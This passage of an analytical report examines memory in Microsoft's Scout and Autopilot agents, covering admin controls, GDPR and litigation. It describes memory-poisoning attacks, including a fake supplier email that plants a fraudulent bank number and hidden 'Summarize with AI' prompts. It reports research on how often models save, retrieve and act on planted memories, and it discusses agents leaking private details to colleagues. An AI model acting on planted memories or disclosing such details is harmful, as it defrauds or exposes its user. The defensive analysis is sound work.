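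Suppose the app rates the news as important and saves a memory such as "The company will drop this supplier in March." The documentation doesn't establish whether this memory inherits the "Confidential" label. Its provenance label would presumably mark it as external, but that label doesn't record how secret a memory is, and an email about the office picnic would get the same one.

The app might refuse to save memories while a session's sensitivity level is raised. The rule about unprotected places might require this, though Microsoft doesn't list the memory store as one of those places. The app might instead save the memory with its sensitivity level, or save only the text.

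The last of these would weaken the protection considerably. Microsoft says each session has a sensitivity level, which rises when Scout reads labelled content. On Thursday the manager opens a new conversation and asks for a message to the project's Teams channel about spring plans. If Scout uses the memory without reopening the email, it may not have read any labelled content in that session. The level would then stay low, and the message could mention the supplier without any warning. Scout normally asks before posting to Teams, so the manager would see the draft first, but she might not remember that this detail was confidential.

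Session history could cause the same problem. Microsoft doesn't say whether the level rises again if Scout searches Monday's conversation and finds its own summary of the email.

An administrator could test this with invented data:

1. Send a test user an email labelled "Confidential" that contains a made-up project name, and have the user ask Scout about it.
2. Check whether a memory with that name appears on the list. If not, ask Scout to remember the project and check again.
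3. Delete the test email, open a new conversation and ask what Scout knows about the project.
4. Look at the session's sensitivity level, and at the tool calls that the app displays, which should help show whether the answer came from a search.

If Scout gives the name and the level hasn't risen, the protection has been lost somewhere between the email and the answer. One test can't show how the app behaves in every case, and a later update could change the result, but an organization would learn more from it than from the documentation. Until someone runs such a test, users should check their memory lists after working with confidential email.

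### How Copilot's memory controls compare

The controls for the separate memory in Microsoft 365 Copilot are much better documented. An administrator can turn this memory off for particular users or the whole tenant through a setting called Enhanced personalization, which is on by default. Users have separate switches for saved memories, chat history and custom instructions, but can't turn any of them back on when an administrator has turned Enhanced personalization off.

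According to Microsoft's documentation from May, when memory is turned off, Copilot stops using saved memories and custom instructions but keeps them. It also keeps the memories it saved from a chat after the chat is deleted.

Copilot's memories are stored in a hidden folder in the user's Exchange mailbox, which also holds their Outlook data. Administrators can find and export the memories with eDiscovery and delete them with another tool, Graph Explorer. They have to search for an item type that the memories share with contacts, so an export can also include the user's address book. The memories appear in the export in a folder named "CopilotMemory". Custom instructions didn't appear in these searches in May.

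| Question | Microsoft 365 Copilot (May 2026 documentation) | Scout desktop app | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user turn memory off? | Yes | No switch documented | No switch documented |
| Can an administrator turn it off? | Yes | Only by blocking the app | Only by denying access to Autopilot |
| Where are the memories? | A hidden mailbox folder | The user's OneDrive | Not documented |
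| Can a legal search find them? | Yes, except custom instructions | Probably, as OneDrive data | Not documented |
| Can an administrator delete them? | Yes | No procedure documented | Not documented |
| Does Purview log changes to memory? | No | Not documented | Not documented |
| Can an administrator restrict what kinds of information it saves? | No | Not documented | Not documented |

Microsoft has changed some of this since May. It told administrators in a notice about Copilot memory that clearer controls for viewing and managing saved memories were scheduled to reach all Copilot Chat users between mid-September and late October.

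These controls probably don't cover the Scout desktop app. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot memory doesn't mention Scout, and the two products keep their memories in different places. A legal search of the manager's mailbox for Copilot memories would miss what Scout had saved in her OneDrive. Anyone searching OneDrive for Scout's memories would need to know what the files look like, which Microsoft doesn't explain. Deleting the OneDrive file might not remove the memories permanently, because the app may keep a local copy and upload it again.

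Autopilot is part of the Copilot app, so Microsoft could have connected it to the same memory and switches, but the company's November description of Autopilot doesn't mention Enhanced personalization or the mailbox folder. An administrator who turns off Copilot's memory may not stop Autopilot from remembering things. Whether an employer should read these memories when it can find them is a question of law and workplace policy.

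### What had arrived by December

The day after the launch, Law (2026), in *Microsoft Scout and the Agentic Upgrade Coming to Teams and M365*, reported that IT teams were worried about data boundaries and compliance. He wrote that Microsoft responded by acknowledging that full tenant-level controls were still in development, and that it expected them later in 2026. He didn't quote Microsoft's statement or list the planned controls, so the later product can't be checked against an exact promise. Law also reported that Microsoft was aiming for general availability in October, but Autopilot was still in early access after that date.

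By late November, Autopilot had its own page in the Microsoft 365 admin center. Microsoft says administrators can use the page to set up the service, handle requests for access and see which groups use Autopilot most. In the Copilot settings, they can choose who gets Autopilot, whether it runs only in the cloud or also on managed devices, and whether its actions need approval.

Administrators' controls have improved since June, when they had to manage the desktop app largely through device policies. An organization can now oversee Autopilot from one place and, because the agent has its own identity, should be able to restrict it without restricting its user. These controls cover access, actions and spending, but Microsoft's description doesn't include a way for administrators to turn off Autopilot's memory, search it or set how long it is kept.

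The November description of Autopilot doesn't mention a memory list for users, despite Nadella's promise at Build of full control over the agent's memory. It explains how to choose the agent's look, name and goals and how to approve its first plan, but not how to see or delete what the agent has remembered.

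## Planted memories and disclosure to other people

An agent with memory can save a false claim from an email and rely on it weeks later. It can also learn private information from its user and repeat it to someone else. A chatbot without memory can also be misled by a false document or repeat something private, but the effect usually ends with the conversation.

### A false claim that outlasts its email

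Suppose someone posing as the manager's supplier emails her a new account number, saying the supplier has changed banks. On Monday she asks Scout to summarize her unread mail. Scout mentions the change in its summary and also saves the new number as a memory. She skims the summary and moves on.

Three weeks later, she asks Scout to fill in a payment form for the supplier's latest invoice. The email isn't part of this conversation, and the company's security staff may have removed it from every mailbox, but the memory is still in her OneDrive. If Scout recalls that memory, the form may contain the fraudster's account number.

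Fake changes of bank details are an old fraud that works without an agent. An agent's memory makes the fraud harder to spot because the manager doesn't see the email and its odd sender address when she pays. She may also trust the number more because it comes from her own agent.

Researchers call planting false memories "memory poisoning." Attackers often do it through prompt injection, hiding instructions to the model in an email, web page or other outside text. The supplier email can plant a false memory just by making a false statement that seems worth saving, without any hidden instructions.

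### Provenance labels

Microsoft documents two defenses against planted memories in the desktop app. It says Scout tags the emails, web pages and Teams messages it reads as untrusted and treats them as data, not instructions. The app also labels each memory Scout saves as session-inferred, imported or external. According to Microsoft's guide, Scout treats external memories as data too, and it "confirms with you before acting on them".

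The distinction between data and instructions helps with some attacks more than others. If an email told Scout to forward the manager's files to an outside address, Scout should be able to report the request without forwarding anything. But the supplier's supposed new account number is already data, so Scout could follow the rule perfectly and still put the wrong number on the form.

The confirmation therefore has to stop this fraud. Before Scout fills in the form, it should tell the manager that the number came from an external source and ask whether to use it. She could then phone the supplier.

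### What the defense depends on

Scout has to label the memory correctly, which can be difficult because information often passes through several places before the app saves it. Microsoft documents the confirmation only for external memories, so Scout might not prompt for it if the label is wrong.

| How the account number reaches memory | What could go wrong with the label |
|---|---|
| Scout saves it straight from the email | Probably little, since this is the case the label is meant for |
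| The manager discusses Scout's summary, and Scout saves the number from the chat | The app might label it session-inferred |
| Scout reads it in a PDF in a shared folder | Microsoft's lists of external content don't mention files |
| The manager exports her memories and imports them on a new laptop | The app might label it imported |

A planted claim can also spread to other memories. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for memory poisoning, distinguishes the entries an attack created from entries that later come to contain the same claim. For example, Scout might use the false number in a payment plan and then save a new memory about the plan, and that memory could have a different label.

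*MemoryDojo* (2026) divides the sessions in which an agent retrieves planted content into three groups: those that retrieve only original entries, only later ones, or both. In an invented example of ten such sessions, four are in the first group and three are in each of the others. If the user had deleted the original entries beforehand, six of the ten sessions would still have retrieved the false claim. A user who finds one planted memory should therefore look for others on the same subject.

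Even if the memory is labeled correctly, the manager has to notice the problem. The documented labels identify the kind of source, not the sender or date, so a memory from the real supplier and one from the fraudster would both be labeled external. Microsoft doesn't say what else the confirmation shows. "Use the account number from an email you received on 3 September?" would give her more to check than "Use the saved account number?" If she has already confirmed dozens of accurate memories, she will probably confirm this one too.

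It also isn't clear what counts as acting on a memory. Filling in a payment form presumably does. But suppose Scout has saved a web page's claim that one courier is the most reliable, and the manager asks it to compare three couriers. Scout could favor that courier in its answer without sending, buying or changing anything, so it might never ask her to confirm the memory.

### Microsoft's research on planted recommendations

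Companies have already tried to plant recommendations of this kind. In February, four months before Scout's launch, Microsoft (2026) published research on "Summarize with AI" buttons that contained hidden instructions. Clicking one opens an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

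Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts of this type from 31 companies. The companies were in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one sold security products. All were real businesses promoting themselves, not criminal groups. Some prompts were meant to save entire passages of marketing copy to memory. Free tools for making the buttons were available online, so a company needed little skill to try this.

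These figures count attempts. Microsoft didn't report how often an assistant saved the recommendation or later repeated it, but said the results varied by assistant and over time. It also said it had added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce several behaviors people had reported earlier.

The research predates Scout's release, so it doesn't show whether the attack works on Scout. The buttons open assistants that accept a ready-made request through a web link, and Microsoft doesn't document such a link for the desktop app. Microsoft also described another method that matches Scout more closely, because Scout reads emails, documents and web pages. An attacker hides instructions in one of these and waits for an assistant to read it.

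Microsoft advised people to check what their assistants remember and delete entries that they don't recall creating. This advice works less well for Scout, which saves memories without being asked, so the manager won't recall creating most of them. She would do better to look for entries that contain company recommendations, payment details or standing instructions to Scout.

### How often planted memories work

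*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) measured attack success as well as attempts. It studied attackers who can't see or change the assistant's memory of a user directly but can alter a document that the assistant will read. An attack succeeds only if the assistant saves the false memory, retrieves it in a later conversation and then behaves as the attacker wants.

To test the first step, the researchers created 700 pairs, each combining a document, such as a news article, legal filing or computer code, with a false memory. In 500 pairs, the memory was meant to change the assistant's statements or assumptions about the user, and in the other 200, how the assistant uses its tools. The researchers developed reusable wording for the attack with an automated search that tried versions and revised those that failed.

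The results varied widely between models. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of cases, and Kimi-K2.6 in up to 95 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 false memories about tool use, so even if it had retrieved and acted on all 15, the attack would have succeeded in only 7.5 percent of those cases.

The researchers tested the later steps in new conversations that did not include the original document. When an agent retrieved a false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, depending on the model. In tests where separate software managed the memories, the full three-step attack changed the assistant's behavior in 41.0 to 73.9 percent of conversations. It succeeded in up to 66 percent of agent tasks related to the planted memory.

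The study appeared in May, before Microsoft released Scout, so these aren't Scout's success rates. They are still relevant because the agent tests ran in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw. But the desktop app seems to store memories differently from OpenClaw, and the confirmation described in Microsoft's documentation could make a large difference to the success rates.

In a hypothetical example, an agent saves 90 percent of false memories, retrieves 80 percent of those and acts on 75 percent of the ones it retrieves, so the attack succeeds 54 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.75). If users reject four out of five false memories when the agent asks, the success rate falls to about 11 percent. If they reject only one in five, it is about 43 percent.

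Pulipaka and colleagues also tested defenses. Some reduced the number of false memories that assistants saved, but their effectiveness varied across models and against attackers who adapted to them. Microsoft hasn't published a success rate for Scout's defense, so customers can't tell how well it would work.

### A private appointment in a group chat

An agent can also reveal accurate memories to the wrong person. Werner told Microsoft's Command Line that if he sent his agent to a colleague, "it shouldn't tell you everything about me." He gave the example of an agent that cancels a meeting and sends its owner's personal information to everyone on the email chain. He thought such problems could be contained, but didn't want restrictions that left the agent with nothing useful to do.

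Suppose the manager now has an Autopilot. In a private chat, she tells it that she has a hospital appointment on Thursday at two and asks it to move a call. The next day, eight people in a project group chat are trying to arrange a meeting for Thursday afternoon. One of them mentions her Autopilot in the chat and asks it why she can't come.

The agent could say that she is at the hospital, which is true and answers the question. Better memory search makes the agent more likely to find this fact. The agent could instead say that she has a personal appointment it can't discuss, but a colleague who knows she has been unwell might guess that the appointment is medical.

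A better reply would be, "She's unavailable from 1:30 to 4:00 but could join at 4:15." The group needs nothing more to arrange the meeting. The agent should reply this way every time, because if it usually explains that she is with a supplier or at the dentist, people will notice when it gives no reason.

The right answer also depends on who is reading. The manager may have told her director about the appointment, but the director is only one of the eight readers, and the agent would have to limit itself to what all of them are allowed to know. It could ask the manager first, but she may not be able to answer on Thursday afternoon.

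Checking ordinary file permissions isn't enough to prevent this. John (2026), in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, reports that Microsoft 365 Copilot shows employees only what they already have permission to see, although security experts warn that this is often a lot. In the group chat, the manager has permission to see her appointment but her colleagues don't, so if the agent checks only her permissions, it will find no reason to withhold the appointment from them. Once the appointment is in a memory, the agent also needs a record of who may be told about it, which none of Scout's three provenance labels provides.

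A planted memory could cause the disclosure. An email might lead the agent to save the false claim that the manager is happy for colleagues to know where she is. The agent would then rely on that claim and tell them her actual location.

### Heartbeat's rule for unattended messages

Colleagues can't address the desktop app this way because only its user has access to the chat window. If the manager asks it to reply to the group, it should show her the message before posting, and she can remove the mention of the hospital. If she has selected "Always allow" for such messages, the reply could go out under her name without her reading it.

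Heartbeat runs while she is away, and Microsoft documents a rule that its outgoing emails and Teams messages use "only generic content - never private data". Under this rule, heartbeat could tell the group that she is unavailable on Thursday afternoon but not that she is at the hospital.

Heartbeat skips actions that normally need approval, so the rule probably matters only after she has allowed it to send messages. The rule may not cover automations, since Microsoft states it only for heartbeat.

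Microsoft doesn't define "generic" or "private". It also doesn't say whether software checks each message or the model is only instructed to follow the rule. Users can customize heartbeat's permissions, but it is unclear whether they can relax this rule. Some would want to, because an unattended status report containing only generic content would be of little use to a director.

### What Autopilot may tell colleagues

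Autopilot needs such a rule more than heartbeat does, because talking to colleagues is part of its job. Microsoft says Autopilot joins conversations "as a working member of the group", where people can ask it to draft a decision document or book a meeting. Quickenden writes that colleagues can interact with a person's Autopilot if that person wishes, so owners may be able to prevent such interactions altogether.

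Microsoft's November introduction doesn't mention a rule like heartbeat's. It says that Autopilot respects the permissions and guardrails an organization sets, but not whether answering a colleague counts as an action that needs approval, whose permissions apply when a colleague asks, or which memories the agent can use in a group. Microsoft may have built in such a rule without mentioning it in a short introduction, but customers shouldn't assume that heartbeat's rule carried over.

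Autopilot's separate identity doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Autopilots* (Baeke, 2026) describes using Microsoft's developer tools to build an agent with its own mailbox and Teams account. Colleagues can email it, add it to a group chat or mention it in a document comment. Baeke's agent summarizes documents people send it, so it has little need for information about anyone's medical appointments. But Autopilot is useful to the manager largely because it has information about her work and her week.

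Shahine gave the agents in his family assistant different security settings and tools, and a work agent could separate its information in a similar way. One part could have access to the reason the manager is busy and pass only the busy times to a second part that talks to colleagues. The group could still arrange its meeting, and the second part couldn't reveal the hospital appointment by mistake because it wouldn't have that information. Microsoft hasn't said whether Autopilot works like this.

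For now, the manager could tell her Autopilot only that she is busy on Thursday afternoon. But it also has access to Outlook, where it could find the hospital's confirmation if that went to her work address.

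## Privacy and governance questions for employers and workers

If the manager mentions a hospital appointment to the Scout desktop app, the app may save it in her OneDrive, which is part of an account her employer controls. The employer might then read it, keep it after she leaves or have to produce it in a lawsuit. Microsoft's documentation explains some of what is technically possible in these situations but little about who is entitled to do what.

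### Concerns at launch

IT departments objected first. Law reported that they were worried about data boundaries and compliance. Jain urged even organizations outside Frontier to start deciding how they would handle always-on agents. Petri, a news site for IT professionals, expected IT departments to spend less time maintaining software and more time supervising agents.

Zbyněk Sopuch, chief technology officer of the data security firm Safetica, told Reworked that OpenClaw had gone from "this is a virus" to part of a flagship product within months, and that "competitive pressure will almost always win in the end". Safetica sells data protection, so he has an interest in the matter, but he is right about how fast this happened. OpenClaw launched in November 2025, and Microsoft announced Scout just over six months later.

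In *Microsoft Announces Scout, an Always-On AI Agent for Teams*, the journalist McCall warned of prompt injection and advised companies to set up governance from the first day. The leaked plan reported by 404 Media raised a separate concern about dependence.

Microsoft responded mostly with controls, some of which it was still developing. It said Scout would have limited permissions for each task and would need a person's approval for sensitive actions. McCall also mentions audit trails and a staged rollout that gave priority to organizations already using Purview. These measures could reassure an administrator about what Scout can open or send, but they don't help a worker find out what the agent has concluded about her and who else may read it.

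### Old data and new conclusions

A company that uses Microsoft 365 already has its email, chats and files on Microsoft's servers, with or without Scout. Microsoft says that Work IQ already draws on 19.5 exabytes of Microsoft 365 data. Some people object that Scout gives Microsoft too much of a company's data, but for these companies the objection is stronger when applied to the requests that the desktop app sends through GitHub Copilot, because those go outside Microsoft 365.

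The conclusions an agent draws can be more sensitive than any of the records behind them. Suppose the manager's account contains a question to HR about sick pay, three cancelled Thursday afternoons and a taxi receipt from a street with a clinic on it. Her employer has had these records for weeks, but nobody has connected them. An agent could do so in seconds and save "Probably having medical treatment on Thursdays." That sentence is new data, and it may be wrong, because she might be driving her father to the clinic.

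Microsoft Copilot now learns about users from their work content, though Microsoft hasn't said that Scout or Autopilot has the same feature. Topedia Blog's *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization* (2026) describes "Work Insights", which draws on a user's Teams chats, emails and meeting transcripts. The feature is on by default for people with a premium Copilot license. Microsoft says it uses the results only to personalize Copilot for that user and doesn't share them with other users.

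The blogger switched personalization off and asked Copilot what it knew about him from his work content. Copilot still answered from the work data but didn't use its saved memory. An organization can therefore do without the stored conclusions and still let Copilot search work data. But administrators can't switch off Work Insights alone, because the setting covers all personalization.

Colleagues draw conclusions about each other all the time, but a director's hunch usually fades, and nobody can search it or copy it to another system. A written memory is easier to correct than a hunch, at least in the desktop app, where the manager can see the list.

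### Whose memory is it?

Shahine told WIRED that "your company essentially hires your assistant," as quoted by McCall. Shahine also described Scout as "managed like an employee", according to NYWICI's *Your AI Colleague Just Clocked In (And It Never Logs Off)*.

Taken literally, the comparison with a human assistant supports the company's claim to own Scout's memory. A human assistant's notes about suppliers and deadlines normally belong to the company, even if only one manager uses them. The company also pays for Scout, administers the account and has the contract with Microsoft.

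Shahine told his own Scout to protect family dinnertime. A human assistant would have remembered this without putting it in a file, so the company couldn't have looked it up. The desktop app can save the same request as text in company storage.

Asking who needs each memory is more useful than asking who owns the whole list. "The supplier wants orders by Tuesday" is a business record, and the firm has a good claim to it. "No meetings before 10:00 because of the school run" is about the manager and her son, and nobody at the firm needs it after she leaves. In the EU, her rights over personal data don't depend on who owns the file.

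### May an employer read what the agent has learned?

An employer has a good case for reading memories after something goes wrong. If Scout put a fraudster's account number on a payment form, a memory may be the best surviving evidence of its source. In an August roadmap entry for Copilot, Microsoft (2026) presented memory retention as a feature for "security, compliance, and investigation scenarios", and Asböck notes that authorized staff can search Copilot's memories during an internal review.

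Routine reading is much harder to defend. The manager knew when she wrote her emails that the company might see them, but the app wrote the memories, perhaps some of them without her noticing. If she hears that HR reads these memories, she will stop telling the agent why she is busy, and it will become less useful to her and to the firm.

European human rights law allows employers to monitor workers under certain conditions. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had monitored a worker's messages, including private ones, on an account he had opened for business, and then dismissed him. The European Court of Human Rights found that Romania's courts had failed to protect his privacy, partly because they hadn't established whether the company had warned him beforehand. By the same reasoning, an employer should tell staff in advance that it may read agent memories, have a specific reason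 each time and read no more than that reason requires. American employers generally have more freedom to search work accounts, especially if they have warned staff in a written policy.

### When the worker leaves

When an organization deletes a departing employee's account, OneDrive's default settings give her line manager access to her files for 30 days before their deletion begins. Microsoft doesn't explain how this applies to Scout's memories. If Microsoft treats them like other files, the line manager could find them among the employee's documents.

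If the firm deleted all the memories, it could lose the record of what she promised a supplier and why a project changed course, and her successor could spend weeks working this out again. But the successor has no use for the school run or the hospital appointment. If someone copied the whole list into the successor's agent, it might start declining meetings before ten.

The manager could go through the list in her last week, copy the work facts into a handover note and delete the rest, unless the firm has a legal duty to preserve it. If she leaves suddenly, someone other than her line manager should sort the list.

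Autopilot complicates this because it has its own identity. When a manager resigns, the company usually keeps her human assistant, and it might also want to give her Autopilot to her successor. In its introduction to Autopilot, Microsoft explains how to create one but not how to reassign or retire one, or what would then happen to its memory.

### Colleagues who never agreed

McCall reports that Shahine asked his agent to log every promise anyone makes to him. The list is useful to him, but it also records other people's behavior. Microsoft's guide to the desktop app includes the sample request "What did John say about the product deadline across all channels?"

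John chose to send those messages, and people have always kept notes on what their colleagues promise. Office work would be nearly impossible if everyone had to agree before a colleague could write anything down. The manager could also find all of John's messages herself with an ordinary search.

The manager probably wouldn't do this herself, but Scout can do it for every colleague every week. It might also save a memory such as "John often misses deadlines", which John didn't write and can't see. If the manager later asks for help with his performance review, that memory could affect the draft. Microsoft says in its responsible-AI material for Scout that an AI system includes "the people affected by it", but it documents no way for someone like John to see or challenge a memory in another person's app.

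John may not know that the agent exists. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Launches AI That Works Like an Executive Assistant* (2026) reported that Scout would appear in internal email and calendars like another employee. That would alert him to the cloud agent, but the desktop app works through the manager's own account.

Under EU law, an employer can often process John's data without his consent if its legitimate interests outweigh the effect on him. A log of agreed deadlines would probably pass this test more easily than a saved judgment of his character. The employer must still tell him about the processing, and he can object.

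### Memories in litigation

Parties to a lawsuit can probably demand relevant memories. In American federal courts, a party can request relevant electronic records in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", and a company would struggle to argue that files in its employees' work accounts don't meet that standard. If the supplier sued over its lost contract, its lawyers would want to see a memory that reads "The company will drop this supplier in March."

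A memory may explain why the agent acted as it did, whether or not the memory was accurate. The company could object that the memory is only a model's paraphrase, possibly of an email the model misread, and that the email itself is better evidence. That is a good reason for a court to give the memory less weight, but a weaker reason for the company to withhold it.

Companies may find it harder to preserve memories than to find them. A company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant records, but an app that deletes old memories when it reaches a limit could destroy some without anyone deciding to. An employee who presses Clear All could do the same, and the court might penalize the company.

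In *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery*, Robbins (2026) warned in May that legal holds, which normally stop the deletion of evidence, didn't preserve Copilot's memories. He also pointed out that the audit log records when someone used Copilot but not what the user or Copilot wrote. Even after October's change to Purview, it wasn't yet clear how compliance officers would use Copilot's memory files, according to a post on Microsoft's community site.

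Scout's memories are in OneDrive, so a hold on the manager's OneDrive would probably preserve them there. The hold wouldn't cover a memory that exists only on her laptop. A company that expects a dispute should copy the memories early.

### An access request under EU law

If the manager works in Dublin, Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives her the right to a copy of everything Scout remembers about her.

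She should send the request to her employer. The GDPR places most duties on the "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data. That is normally the employer, since it chose to give her Scout for its own business. Microsoft is normally the "processor", which handles the data on the employer's instructions and must help the employer respond. If Microsoft or another provider uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use. The separate terms for GitHub Copilot make it harder to tell who has which role there.

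The employer normally has one month to reply, which it can extend by two more for complex requests. The manager can already see her memory list, but Article 15 also requires the employer to explain why it uses the data, who receives it, how long it expects to keep it and, if the data didn't come from her, where it came from. Scout's provenance labels would help only a little in identifying the source. The employer would struggle to state a retention period, since Microsoft doesn't document one.

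A worker's copy of their personal data should include the agent's guesses about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data, because personal data can include opinions about a person as well as facts. A guess such as "probably having medical treatment on Thursdays" would also count, even if it is false. Because it is information about health, it also gets extra protection under Article 9 of the GDPR.

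She then asks her employer to erase the memories. Article 17 gives her this right only in certain cases, such as when the employer no longer needs the data, had no lawful basis for using it, or can't justify keeping it after she objects. The likely results for four invented memories are these:

| Memory | Does she get a copy? | Can she have it erased? |
|---|---|---|
| "No meetings before 10:00 because of the school run" | Yes | Probably, once she no longer wants Scout to use it |
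| "Probably having medical treatment on Thursdays" | Yes | Very probably, since the employer would need a special justification to keep it |
| "John promised her the designs by Friday" | Yes, perhaps without John's name | Less likely while the project needs it |
| "She told the supplier that the contract was safe" | Yes | No, while the employer needs it for a legal claim |

Deleting entries from the list may not be enough, because the employer must also deal with any copies in session history, on her laptop or with a model provider. An employer whose retention policy preserves deleted Copilot memories would need a lawful reason to keep them after granting a similar request about Copilot.

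John can make an access request too, but his would be much harder to answer. In a company of 500 people, each with up to 200 memories, there could be 100,000 entries to check, and some might refer to him only as "the designer". The employer might ask him to narrow his request, but it couldn't refuse just because the records are in other people's accounts.

### Impact assessments and works councils

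The employer should have considered these questions before switching Scout on, because Article 35 of the GDPR requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Under EU regulators' 2017 guidelines, processing that meets two of nine criteria for high risk usually requires an assessment. Scout seems to meet at least two. It is a new technology, and it processes data about employees, who are classed as vulnerable in the guidelines because they can't easily refuse their employer.

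The assessment has to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. Where appropriate, the employer must also ask workers or their representatives for their views. Signing Microsoft's attestation doesn't replace any of this. An employer would find it hard to complete the assessment without knowing how long GitHub Copilot keeps the requests. If a high risk remains despite the safeguards, the employer must consult the regulator before the processing starts.

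In Germany, a company's works council, which employees elect to represent them, has a say before the employer introduces technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. An agent that keeps a log of promises could well count as such technology.

Neither the launch reports by Law and McCall nor Quickenden's November account of Autopilot mentions a regulator, works council or court acting on either product. This is weak evidence that none has acted, because the launch reports came too early to cover such action and works councils often negotiate in private.
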